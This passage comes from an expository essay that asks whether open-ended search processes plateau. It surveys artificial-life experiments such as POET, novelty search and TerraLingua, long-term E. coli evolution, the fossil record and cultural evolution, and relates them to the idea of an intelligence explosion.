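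Adaptation did not follow the same curve as complexity. A typical organism from each session clearly beat the previous session's population in 57 cases out of 100 and clearly lost in 20. One body form appeared as the number of essential instructions fell from more than 30 to fewer than ten, but a later example of it still won its contests. The plateau in complexity may also be partly an artefact, because later organisms ran so slowly that the last session contained less than a quarter as many updates as the first. This slowdown also made the contests less sensitive.

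The complexity measure follows one in MODES, a toolbox that Emily Dolson and colleagues published in 2019. MODES separately measures change, novelty, complexity and ecological diversity, rather than assigning a system to a single class, and counts only lineages that persist. Moreno and colleagues favour this approach because the qualities they tracked were only loosely connected. But it leaves open what each measure should count. A test that disables one instruction at a time, for example, misses two that back each other up, because disabling either alone does no harm. A second measure counted the signals that cells use to sense and influence their surroundings. This count nearly tripled from one body form to the next to appear, while the number of essential instructions fell by 12.

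### A world of language models

Artificial worlds may plateau because their organisms are simple and can interact in only a few ways. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a world whose inhabitants are language models, which start with a vast stock of human ideas. Twenty of them begin on a grid, where they must find food, can give or steal energy, and can have offspring with slightly altered personality traits. None lives longer than 100 steps. They can leave written notes, which others can read, edit or destroy after the writer has died. The models' weights never change, so any lasting progress has to accumulate in the notes.

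The inhabitants' notes included food maps, rules for sharing energy, commands, and manifestos against those commands. A separate language model rated each note's novelty from 0 to 5 by comparing it with all earlier notes in the run. Most scored zero, and in the main version of the world only 0.4% scored above 3. The model also traced which notes built on earlier ones. The longest chains averaged 175 notes in the main version and 102 in a version with plentiful food, even though the share of notes scoring above 3 was about four times higher with plentiful food. The researchers conclude that novelty alone is a poor sign of open-endedness, and that the main version is open-ended because its inhabitants kept building on earlier work.

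That is evidence of accumulation, but the runs were too short to show much about a plateau. They could last at most 3,000 steps, and in the main version the population died out after 1,671 on average, or about 17 full lifetimes. The novelty scores are also hard to interpret. A note reading "Hello, I'm alive!" received a 5 because no note came before it. The judge compares notes only with others from the same run, so an idea the models learned from human writing can still count as new.

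### What counts as new

Whether these worlds support the first premise of the analogy depends on what counts as improvement. If producing new variants is enough, the premise is doubtful, because Geb and the small Hash Chemistry grids kept producing them. The premise is much stronger if improvement means greater complexity, which rose little or levelled off in most of these worlds unless experimenters added tasks or space. Complexity is also closer to what matters for an intelligence explosion, which requires growing ability and not just more programs.

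In *Creativity in Evolution*, Taylor similarly separates open-endedness from creativity. Taylor allows that some artificial worlds may keep producing new and successful individuals, but finds that most innovations are "more-of-the-same", such as tighter code. A creative system would evolve new ways of sensing and affecting its surroundings. By that standard, Tierra's parasites were a modest achievement, since they exploited a form of interaction that Ray had built in. Standish questions whether individuals are the right thing to measure. He points out that the complexity of life on Earth has grown more clearly in ecosystems than in single organisms, and suggests looking for the same pattern in Tierra, though he knew of no good way to measure ecosystem complexity there.

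A related limitation of the activity statistics is that an experimenter must decide in advance what counts as a component. The statistics would not directly register a new kind of component that evolved during the run, so they could miss continuing progress. Bedau and colleagues accept this but expect a major innovation to show up indirectly. For example, a count of cell types would have jumped when multicellular life appeared, even if nobody had thought to count multicellular organisms. Bedau and colleagues found no such jump in Echo.

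## Why do artificial worlds stall, and what keeps them going?

When an artificial world stalls, an experimenter can change one thing about it and see whether progress resumes. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, argues that a world needs five things to keep producing surprising new organisms: individuals robust enough to reproduce, room for a practically unlimited variety of organisms and interactions, parents that can have offspring more complex than themselves, mutations that often lead to other viable organisms, and a continuing drive to change. Taylor claims that these five are sufficient together. No experiment has settled whether they are, but several have added something that an earlier search lacked, and progress then continued much further in some than in others.

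### Tests that became too easy

In *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps the contents of two positions if they are in the wrong order. Comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again sorts any three numbers. The aim is to use as few comparisons as possible. For 16 numbers, human designers had got down to 65 comparisons in 1962, 63 in 1964, and 62 and then 60 in 1969.

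Hillis put 65,536 sorting networks on a grid, where each mated with others nearby. Each network started with the 32 comparisons that open most of the best human designs, and its remaining comparisons were random. A network's score was the share of sample inputs it sorted correctly, and only the better half of each generation reproduced. One design, or a few equally good ones, soon took over the grid, and progress tended to stop after a few hundred generations. The best network had 65 comparisons, no better than the 1962 design.

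Local optima were only part of the trouble. After a few generations, nearly every viable network also passed most of the tests, so the scores no longer separated good networks from better ones. Hillis therefore let the tests evolve too. Each test, or "parasite," was a set of 10 to 20 inputs and scored a point for every input that the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. Whenever a flawed design became common, inputs that exposed the flaw spread, and the design lost its advantage. These runs showed no tendency to get stuck even after tens of thousands of generations, and the best network had 61 comparisons.

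That is a clear gain, but the network still used one more comparison than the best human design. Hillis's format also ruled out networks with fewer than 60 comparisons, so the search had almost reached its lower limit. The population kept changing for tens of thousands of generations, but the best network did not necessarily improve steadily over that time. Some of the gain may also have come from faster testing, since each network now needed only a few tests per generation and the runs could last longer.

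### Going round in circles

Populations that evolve against each other can keep changing without making lasting progress. Suppose parasites supply difficult inputs of two kinds, and a network can cope with either kind but not both. While the first kind is common, networks that cope with it spread. Parasites then do better with the second kind, so networks that cope with that spread instead, and soon parasites do better with the first kind again. Each change is an improvement against the current opponents, but both populations end up back where they started. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) likens this cycling to an endless game of rock-paper-scissors, with continual progress in the short term but none in the long term.

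Cycling is more likely when winning is intransitive, as in that game, where paper beats rock and rock beats scissors but paper does not beat scissors. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) notes that intransitivity is hard to eliminate in games with many strategies, and that it can help by keeping a single strategy from taking over. Coevolution can also fail through disengagement, which is more likely if the task favours one side. If the parasites found inputs that no network could sort, every network would score zero and selection would have no basis for choosing among them.

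A common remedy for cycling is to keep past opponents in an archive and test newcomers against them too, so that a strategy that beats only the current opponents no longer counts as an improvement. This makes progress more reliable, but it doesn't give the populations anything new to become good at. Hillis's networks could only get better at sorting 16 numbers.

### Evolving the obstacle course

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let the tasks themselves evolve. A simulated two-legged walker, controlled by a neural network, has to cross a two-dimensional course with gaps, stumps and rough ground. POET maintains a population of courses, each with its own walker, and repeats these steps:

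1. Make mutated copies of courses whose walkers already do well, for example with wider gaps.
2. Discard copies that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and add the most unusual of the rest. If the population is full, retire the oldest courses.
3. Train each walker on its own course.
4. From time to time, try the walkers on each other's courses, and replace any walker that a visitor outperforms.

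The same training method fails if it starts from scratch on the courses POET ends up with. Wang and colleagues tried it five times on each of three such courses. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 that counts as success. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because they lost 100 points for falling and none for standing still. Training a walker on gradually harder courses leading up to the target worked fairly well for the easier targets but not for the harder ones.

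Much of POET's success came from moving walkers between courses. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. It was stuck at a local optimum, and 3,000 more iterations of training did not change its gait. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it had to learn to stand and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349. The shuffling gait reached 309 with the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues switched off these transfers, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category.

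Still, the original POET described a course with only a few numbers, such as the range of gap widths, and each number had a maximum. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on longer runs by counting the new courses that POET both created and solved. They excluded courses that were too easy or too hard for every walker so far in the run. The original version's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations.

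Enhanced POET generates each course with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations can add nodes and connections to this network, so courses start out simple and can keep getting more intricate. To test whether a course is different, Enhanced POET ranks all the walkers by how well they do on it, and treats the course as novel if the ranking is unusual. For example, a walker that holds one leg up may come last on flat ground and first on a course with high stumps.

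With these changes, the count rose almost in a straight line for all 60,000 iterations, slowing slightly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to learn. A run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

Enhanced POET changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new course format. But Wang and colleagues had also tested the new novelty measure and the new transfer rule separately, with the old format. Each produced the same range of difficulty as before, though the novelty measure took 82% more computation and the transfer rule took 20% less. The richer format is therefore the most likely reason the count kept rising.

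The count probably would not rise forever. Wang and colleagues expect it to flatten once there are no new courses left that the walker's body can physically cross, though they describe the algorithm as "arguably unbounded". This would be niche exhaustion across the whole domain. The count is also a poor measure of how capable any one walker has become, because the walkers tended to specialise in particular kinds of course.

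### Dropping the goal

The walkers that froze in front of a gap show how a goal can cause a stall. Selection for a high score eliminates candidates that do worse now but could lead to something better later. Novelty search takes the drastic step of ignoring the goal during selection and rewarding candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. It compares each candidate's behaviour x with the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past novelties:

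novelty(x) = [d(x, μ₁) + d(x, μ₂) + … + d(x, μₖ)] / k

Here μ₁ to μₖ are those similar behaviours, and d measures how much two behaviours differ. A high average means few candidates have done anything like this before.

The best-known test of novelty search uses a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends near the goal. In the goal-based version, a robot scores more the closer it finishes to the goal, so the population collects in the dead ends. In the novelty version, a robot's behaviour is simply the place where it finishes, and it scores more for finishing where few others have. A third version selects robots at random. Each run allowed up to 250,000 trials. The runs that produced a robot able to reach the goal were as follows:

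| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tried |

In the hard maze, selecting for the goal did no better than selecting at random. The last row shows when novelty search fails. In a closed maze, robots soon run out of easy new places to finish and can reach others only by navigating better. With two walls removed, a robot can always finish somewhere new by heading in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about mazes.

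The result also depends on what the experimenter counts as different. If the measure records only a robot's distance from the goal, robots in opposite corners count as identical, and novelty search solves the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Novelty search is good at escaping local optima, but it does not expand the search space. In a closed maze, it will stall once robots have ended their runs in every part of it.

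### Keeping the best of every kind

Novelty search doesn't try to make any particular kind of behaviour better. Quality-diversity algorithms do, by looking for many different candidates that are each good of their kind. *MAP-Elites*, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced, is among the simplest. Suppose a designer of walking robots cares about height and weight, and divides each into ten ranges, which gives a grid of 100 cells. The procedure, as *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) sets it out, then runs like this:

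1. Score some starting robots and put each in the cell that matches its height and weight.
2. Pick a stored robot at random and make a slightly changed copy.
3. Measure the copy's height, weight and walking speed.
4. If its cell is empty or holds a slower robot, store the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Go back to step 2.

A slow but very tall robot survives because it competes only with other tall robots. Its shorter descendants may be faster than anything in the cells they land in, so a lineage can get around a local optimum by way of an unusual design. One design can't take over the whole archive the way one took over Hillis's grid. As long as the scores are reliable and the task stays the same, the design in a cell is never replaced by a worse one.

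The method needs a large number of trials, which Mouret (2018) aimed to reduce in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. The grid also limits progress. Once all 100 cells are full, the search can only replace robots with faster ones of the same kind. A finer grid or a third feature would make room for more kinds, but in the basic algorithm a person has to add it.

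### Organisms that make room for others

In nature, organisms themselves open up new niches. Giraffes, for instance, could not have evolved before there were trees. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, made this one of four conditions that they think any open-ended world must meet:

- To reproduce, an individual must first do something nontrivial.
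- New kinds of individual create new ways of meeting that requirement.
- Individuals decide for themselves where and how to interact with the world.
- The format puts no limit on how large and complex individuals can become.

None of the four refers to competition. Soros and Stanley suspect that ranking individuals by merit blocks promising lines of descent, much as the goal did in the maze.

To test the condition about new opportunities, they built a world called Chromaria. Its creatures are coloured shapes that start at the centre and move around looking for a place to settle. Each creature gets one attempt to settle, which succeeds only if the mix of colours it senses there is close enough to its own. Creatures that succeed take turns reproducing, and their bodies stay where they settled. At first only the colourful borders of the world offer suitable places, but every settled body adds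 a patch of colour that later creatures may match.

Soros and Stanley then made the creatures unable to sense one another, so that settled bodies no longer created opportunities. They ran ten worlds with this handicap and ten without, each for 50,000 reproductions, using two different starting creatures. The population spread into new areas and new colours in the normal worlds, but not in the handicapped ones. The creatures' routes also varied much more in the normal worlds, where the average variance in position was 1,273 against 380 for one starting creature and 1,579 against 625 for the other.

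This is good evidence that Chromaria stalls without such interactions, but much weaker evidence that it keeps going with them. Greater variety over 50,000 reproductions doesn't rule out a later plateau, and the worlds descended from one of the starting creatures all ended up with a similar pattern of rings. The other three conditions were not tested. Tierra's parasites also depended on opportunities created by other programs, yet Tierra still ran low on novelty.

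### Better parts or changing rules

A possible reason is that organisms can only create opportunities out of what the world contains. Taylor, in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, distinguishes three kinds of open-endedness, according to how far a new organism departs from an observer's initial description of the world. For a world of simulated walking creatures, they look like this:

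| Kind | What keeps appearing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | new combinations or values of features already in the description | a limb of a new length |
| Expansive | new features that fit existing concepts | legs, where creatures had only slithered |
| Transformational | features that require a new concept | flight |

Taylor considers how organisms can affect their own evolution and one another's, including through arms races, changes to their surroundings and changes to how mutation works. All of these can keep a population evolving, but only through possibilities that the description already covers, so they are sources of exploratory open-endedness. This is a shift from Taylor's 2015 list, in which a changing landscape supplied the continuing drive. Exploratory open-endedness may still last a very long time, since there can be too many combinations for evolution to try in the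 lifetime of the universe.

The other two kinds depend on what organisms are made of, and can arise in two ways. A part with several properties may evolve for one purpose and then happen to be useful for another, but most simulated parts have too few properties for that. The other way is to combine parts that can do something new together, as subroutines can in a program. Batteries joined in a row only give a higher voltage. By this standard, Enhanced POET's new courses look exploratory, because its format could express any shape of ground from the start, and the walker had the same body and task throughout.

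Taylor points out that physics and chemistry always allowed these possibilities, and life gradually evolved ways to use them without any new physical laws. A simulated world could likewise have much richer fixed rules, or it could take in new material while it runs, for instance from the internet.

Alyssa Adams and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the rules should instead change with the state of the system. A deterministic world of n on-off cells has 2ⁿ possible states, so under fixed rules it must start repeating itself within 2ⁿ steps. If the rules for those cells depend on m other cells around them, a repeat may take up to 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ steps. The cells and their surroundings together can still follow fixed rules, so the proposal is compatible with unchanging laws of physics. It removes one barrier to open-endedness, but a long sequence without repeats need not contain anything useful or well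 adapted.

Taylor is also concerned that a mutation procedure written into the simulator can change only in ways the programmer provided for. If the organisms carry out the procedure themselves, it can evolve, and so can its capacity to evolve further. This comes closer to recursive self-improvement than anything in POET, whose procedure for creating courses and training walkers stays the same throughout a run.

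### Open-ended for whom?

Taylor's categories depend on an observer's description of the world, so a better-informed observer might classify the same event differently. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, put the observer at the centre of their definition. A system produces a series of outputs, and an observer who has seen the first t of them tries to predict output T. Call the expected error L(t, T). The system is open-ended for that observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable:

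- Novel: whatever t the observer stops at, and whichever later output T one picks, there is an even later output T′ that is harder to predict, so L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnable: seeing more of the series always helps, so L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing random static fails the first test because the observer soon learns how the static is distributed, and after that no picture is harder to predict than any other. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels fails the second, because nothing on the old channels helps the observer predict the next one. Both would score well on a simple count of new patterns, which is the weakness of Hash Chemistry's pattern counts.

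The errors the definition refers to are those of a particular observer, with its own memory, background and idea of which mistakes matter. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but incomprehensible. A student of aerospace engineering would find them new and could learn from them. An alien with vast knowledge of the subject would understand them but find nothing new. The system is open-ended only for the student, although it does the same thing in all three cases.

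So whether a system has plateaued may depend on who is observing it. Someone reading ever harder encyclopedia articles would eventually forget the early ones that later ones rely on, and would no longer be able to learn from the series even though new articles kept coming. An AI with a better memory might still find the series open-ended. Hughes and colleagues treat human observers as the most important ones for safety, because people can't oversee discoveries they can no longer follow.

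The definition also allows for systems that are open-ended only for a while. One example is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its new abilities kept surprising observers for about a month of training, then began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. Increasing either one let the agent handle a wider range of environments, so the levelling off was not a fixed limit of the method. They expect POET to plateau as well, once its walkers can cross every possible terrain.

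A system could meet the definition without producing an intelligence explosion. Novelty requires the observer's error to keep rising, but the rises can shrink like the gains in Chalmers's halving series, so that the error never passes a fixed level. The definition also covers every future output, so no finite run can confirm that a system meets it, just as no finite run of Avida could confirm a limit on fitness.

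### Letting AI guide the search

If an open-ended search must produce things that a human observer finds new and can learn from, it needs a way to recognise them. Older systems used hand-written measures, such as the robot's final position in the maze. Hughes and colleagues argue that large models trained on human data have learned much of what people find interesting. Such a model can therefore propose meaningful changes to a candidate, instead of the random ones made by ordinary mutation, and judge which results are worth pursuing.

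Researchers have since used AI methods to search across many artificial worlds as well as within single ones. In 2025 Thomas Michel and colleagues explored Flow-Lenia, a world in which a conserved "matter" flows across a grid and carries the parameters of its own local rules. The rules at any spot therefore depend on what is there, which is close to what Adams and colleagues had in mind. Michel's team used an "AI scientist", a curiosity-driven search algorithm. It sets itself targets for statistics of a whole simulation, such as its evolutionary activity or how far a computer can compress it, and then looks for starting conditions that reach them. It found a much wider range of behaviour than random sampling did. But that variety is spread across many simulations, so it doesn't show that any one of them would keep producing new things.

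Digital Red Queen (Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, January 2026) uses a language model to run an arms race between programs in Core War, a 1980s game in which programs in a shared memory try to crash one another. In each round, the model writes and modifies programs to find one that can defeat all previous winners, not just the latest, which guards against cycling. Over many rounds, the programs got better against a wide range of opponents, including human-written programs that had played no part in their evolution.

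The programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike, as if they were converging on one general strategy. That is encouraging if the goal is a strong Core War program, but less so if the goal is endless variety. The language model did not change from round to round, so better programs did not make it any better at writing the next ones.

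## Do living things and human culture stall too?

The third premise of the analogy is that niche exhaustion comes from features common to search processes. If so, it should also appear outside computers. Biologists can look for it in laboratory populations and in the fossil record. Human culture offers another test, since people also vary what they inherit and keep what works.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

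In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestral strain. The experiment has reached 82,000 generations, according to Michigan State University (2025). Every day, a researcher moves 1% of each culture into fresh medium. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations, and then run out of glucose, their main food.

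Every 500 generations, researchers freeze a sample of each population. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so evolved bacteria can compete against their ancestors. A harmless genetic marker makes one competitor's colonies red and the other's white. Researchers count the colonies before and after the competition to calculate how fast each population grew. The evolved population's fitness is its growth rate divided by its ancestor's.

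Fitness here means success in competition. *The stagnation paradox* points out that a fitter strain does not necessarily outgrow its ancestor when the two are grown separately. When grown alone, the evolved populations produce fewer but larger cells than the ancestor.

Since the environment hardly changes, one might expect the bacteria to run out of improvements. Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007), in *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, called a plateau in fitness the most consistent result of more than two decades of such experiments. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski challenged this view with data from 50,000 generations. They fitted the same two kinds of curve that Wiser and colleagues later tried on Avida:

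- hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431)
- power law: w = (1 + 0.00515t)⁰·⁰⁹⁵

Here the hyperbola's limit is a fitness of about 1.70. The power law has no limit, but after the early rapid gains, each tenfold increase in generations multiplies fitness by only about 1.24. Under the power law, reaching a fitness of 2.25 would take a million generations, or more than 400 years at the experiment's pace.

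The power law fitted better, and it also predicted better. When Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski fitted both curves to the first 20,000 generations alone, the hyperbola consistently underestimated the later gains, while the power law got them about right. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, then tested the old curves on new data. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with samples from nine populations. (The other three no longer suited the standard test.) The average gains were as follows:

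| Generations | Hyperbola predicted | Power law predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Whole period | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

If the power law is wrong, it underestimates fitness gains, though the excess over its prediction was only marginally significant. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, recalculated fitness per daily cycle instead of per generation and found the same long-term trend. The ranking of the populations, however, changed at almost every time point.

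The curve is less informative about why progress slows. According to *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014), a slowing curve alone barely distinguishes between rival models, including models in which mutations do not affect one another's benefits. It is also unclear how widely the power law applies. Wiser's doctoral thesis (2015) found it in both the simplest and the most complex Avida environments he studied, but the bounded curve fitted better in the later Avida study.

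The bacteria don't fit either side of the argument by analogy well. They haven't run out of improvements, even in a constant environment. A self-improving AI whose ability followed the same curve would never reach a ceiling, but it would never come close to an intelligence explosion either.

### Where the new improvements come from

In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024) directly examined the beneficial mutations available to bacteria at different stages of evolution. They inserted short pieces of DNA at more than 100,000 places in the genomes of ancestral and evolved bacteria, usually disabling a gene, and measured how each insertion changed fitness. In one population, 6.8% of insertions were beneficial to the ancestor, 4.3% to bacteria from generation 2,000, and 3.2% to bacteria from generation 15,000.

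The beneficial mutations were mostly different ones each time, so this was not simply a fixed supply being used up. Only 5.9% of those that would have helped the ancestor still helped at generation 2,000. About three-quarters had become neutral, and the rest had become harmful. Most of the mutations that helped at generation 2,000 would have been neutral or harmful in the ancestor.

Redundancy explains some of this turnover. A bacterium may benefit from shutting down a process it no longer needs, which it can do by disabling any one of several genes. Once one is disabled, disabling the others brings no further benefit. Earlier mutations can also make a previously useless mutation helpful. The method mostly detects the effects of breaking genes, so it misses many subtler improvements, but it does show that the supply of improvements in a niche isn't fixed, because each step uses up some and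 makes others available.

Some steps leave less room for later improvement than others. Of the nine populations that Lenski and colleagues tested, the one with the lowest fitness at generation 40,000 gained the least over the next 20,000 generations, although it might have been expected to have the most room to improve. Lenski and colleagues suspect that a mobile piece of DNA, which had caused unusually many disruptive mutations in this population, had moved it into a part of the landscape with fewer opportunities to improve.

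### A food that only one population learned to use

The medium also contains citrate, at about twelve times the concentration of glucose, because it follows an unchanged recipe from 1950. *E. coli* normally cannot take citrate into the cell when oxygen is present, but one population evolved the ability to do so after about 31,000 generations. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli in a novel citrate-only resource environment* (Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues, 2020) describes how a duplicated stretch of DNA switched on an inactive transporter gene. Later mutations improved the new ability, and the population grew several-fold. None of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability to import citrate in the presence of oxygen after 70,000 generations.

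To find out why citrate use took so long to evolve, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues added the active transporter gene to bacteria from earlier in the population's history (*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, 2018). The gene seems to have raised even the original ancestor's fitness by about 1%. But it harmed 11 of 23 strains from later generations, reducing fitness by more than 20% in five of them. The population had to evolve past this harmful effect before citrate use could be beneficial again.

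Competition was the other barrier. Early in the experiment, many mutations improved growth on glucose by much more than 1%, so bacteria carrying them would have driven out a weak citrate user before it could improve. Weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve only after adaptation to glucose had slowed. A plateau in one niche can therefore make it easier to enter another, because small initial gains in the new niche no longer have to compete with large gains in the old one.

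The new niche was also hard to adapt to. Blount and colleagues let twelve populations of citrate users evolve on citrate alone for 2,500 generations. Their growth improved, but many cells kept dying. Two of the evolved strains tested were substantially less fit than their ancestors in the medium where they had evolved.

### Early bursts in the history of life

In an adaptive radiation, one lineage splits into many species with different ways of life, as happened with the finches of the Galápagos. On the classic account, evolution is fast while niches are empty and slows as they fill. This pattern is the closest biological counterpart to the burst and plateau seen in artificial worlds.

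The evidence from comparing animal groups is divided. In 2010, Luke Harmon and colleagues looked for an early burst of evolution in the body sizes and shapes of living species from 49 animal groups, and found little support for one. In 2013, Martin Hughes, Sylvain Gerber and Matthew Wills studied 98 animal groups in the fossil record and found that variety of form tended to peak early in a group's history.

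The difference in data may explain part of the conflict. A study of living species can miss an early burst if most of the species from that burst have died out. Fossil studies usually score a limited list of features, so measured variety can level off while bodies keep changing in ways the list leaves out.

Animal body plans seem to make a stronger case for early exhaustion, but this is partly a result of how biologists classify animals. Most phyla, the broadest groups of animals, first appear in the fossil record during or before the Cambrian period, which ended about 485 million years ago. Biologists give the rank of phylum to very old branches of the tree, so a branch that split off recently would not count as one, however strange its members looked. Bradley Deline and colleagues avoided this problem in 2018 by measuring differences in form across the whole animal kingdom. They found that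 several phyla, including the arthropods and the chordates (the group that contains vertebrates), had evolved a far wider range of forms than they had in the Cambrian, apparently in part because some of their members moved onto land.

Jablonski (2017) reports in *Approaches to Macroevolution* that the number of species can grow before, during or after the variety of forms does. So a group may stop producing new body shapes but keep producing new species, much as the small Hash Chemistry grids kept producing new patterns.

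Diversification often slows within individual groups, but the long rise in the number of fossil families suggests that life as a whole has kept diversifying. A researcher who studied only one group might reasonably, but wrongly, have predicted a general plateau.

### How life makes new niches

Organisms themselves create much of that room, as trees did for giraffes. Biologists call it niche construction when organisms alter the environments in which they and others evolve. Borg, Buskell and colleagues give beaver dams and termite mounds as examples in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*.

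The largest case is oxygen, which photosynthetic bacteria released as waste. It began to build up in the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago. It was poisonous to many existing organisms but let others extract far more energy from their food, which later helped support large, active animals.

In what biologists call a major transition, organisms that used to reproduce separately come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. This is how single cells became multicellular bodies and some solitary insects became colonies. Such a transition changes what selection can work on. Once cells share a body, mutations can adjust how the cells divide the work, and variations such as a better eye or a longer limb become possible. Organisms with longer limbs were not neighbours of any lone cell in the search space.

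Some transitions also improve the mechanism of inheritance. Borg and colleagues note that the first self-copying molecules were not DNA and copied themselves inaccurately, and that accurate copying evolved later. It lets organisms keep long genetic instructions that frequent errors would destroy. Natural evolution has therefore changed both its search space and its search procedure without any understanding of either. But these changes were extremely slow. Life existed for billions of years before the first animals, so an open-ended search may still appear to be on a plateau for most of its history.

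### Is greater complexity favoured?

The most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than anything that lived three billion years ago. Selection may have favoured complexity, but random change is a simpler explanation. Life began close to the lowest complexity at which it could survive. If lineages then changed at random, some would become more complex, but none could become much simpler than the first organisms. Maximum and average complexity would both rise, even if no lineage tended to become more complex.

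Jablonski calls this a passive trend. In an active trend, change in one direction is more common, or species on one side multiply faster or survive better. The increase in the average size of mammals, for example, looks mostly passive. Mammals started small, and although some, such as elephants and whales, became very large, the most common size today is still about 100 grams.

Biologists can distinguish the two by comparing ancestors with their descendants. Daniel McShea did this for mammal backbones in the 1990s and found no general bias towards greater complexity. In 2008, Sarah Adamowicz, Andy Purvis and Matthew Wills found such a bias in crustaceans. In at least 10 of 12 comparisons between extinct groups and related living ones, the later group had more specialised limbs. The two findings are compatible because a group can have a strong trend even if the larger group containing it has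 none.

If the overall rise in complexity is mainly passive, it is weak evidence that evolution tends to build ever more capable organisms. It would show only that evolution can reach great complexity when a huge number of lineages change in no particular direction for long enough. Active trends would better support the expectation that a search will keep improving, but limb specialisation in crustaceans is very different from general ability.

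### Evolving better mutations

Evolvability, the capacity to produce useful variation, is hard to explain because selection acts on the organisms that exist now, while the benefit of better mutations comes later. The crudest way to get more variation is a higher mutation rate. In the *E. coli* experiment, three of the nine populations that Lenski and colleagues tested had evolved mutation rates roughly 100 times the original. These three were the fittest, but the fitness of a typical pair of the nine populations differed by only several per cent. Most of the extra mutations were useless or harmful.

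Michael Barnett, Lena Meister and Paul Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, obtained a much better targeted result. They made lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* switch repeatedly between producing cellulose and not producing it. Each switch required a mutation. If a lineage failed to produce the required type in time, the researchers replaced it with a copy of a successful one, so lineages competed on how readily they could evolve.

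After three years, some lineages had a short, repeated sequence of DNA in a gene that affects cellulose production. Cells often add or drop a repeat by mistake when they copy such sequences. Either error switched the gene off, and a later one could switch it back on. Mutations at this spot were up to 10,000 times as frequent as in the original lineage, while the rest of the genome avoided the harm of a higher mutation rate.

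The experiment shows that a search can improve its own variation without understanding itself. Selection among lineages eliminated those that varied badly. This required many failures, and the improvement was narrow. The bacteria became good at switching between two states that their ancestors had already needed, which helps only as long as future challenges resemble past ones.

### When culture takes off

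Borg and colleagues define culture as information that passes between individuals through social learning. They argue that although many animals have culture, only human culture is open-ended, and that it became so fairly recently in evolutionary terms, after a long bounded period. They suggest that human culture may escape local optima more easily than genes do because a person can learn from any number of people, combine ideas within a single lifetime, and plan ahead.

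Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, built a simulation to find out when such a change might occur. A society consists of two strings of 0s and 1s. One stands for its technology and the other for its needs, problems and goals. The length of a string is its complexity, and the similarity of the two strings, E, is the share of needs that the technology meets. In each generation, the society earns resources

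R = (length of needs × E) − (length of technology × (1 − E))

If both strings have 100 digits and E is 0.8, the society gains 80 − 20 = 60 units of resources. If E is 0.5, it gains nothing. The society uses its resources to try changing the strings, and each attempt flips, removes or adds one digit. Depending on the strength of selection, it adopts some changes whatever their effect and others only if they improve the match. Winters and Charbonneau varied the strength of selection on technology and on needs separately, from 0.01 to 0.99, and ran 1,000 simulations for each combination.

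About 98% of all runs ended because the society ran out of resources. Under weak selection, the technology and needs strings drifted apart and the society soon collapsed. Societies lasted longest on average under the strongest selection on both strings, but most that survived got stuck. Their technology and needs fitted each other so closely that hardly any change was an improvement, and the average string length stayed at about 11 digits. The share of runs that survived all 10,000 generations was highest, at only 11.4%, with selection of 0.95 on technology and 0.80 on needs.

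A few societies passed a threshold and kept growing, some of them faster and faster. Winters and Charbonneau identify three conditions for this:

- Random changes keep disturbing the match between technology and needs, so that there is always something to improve.
- Selection is strong enough to repair the match, and favours changes that lengthen the strings.
- Resources grow, which pays for more attempts and makes further useful additions easier to find.

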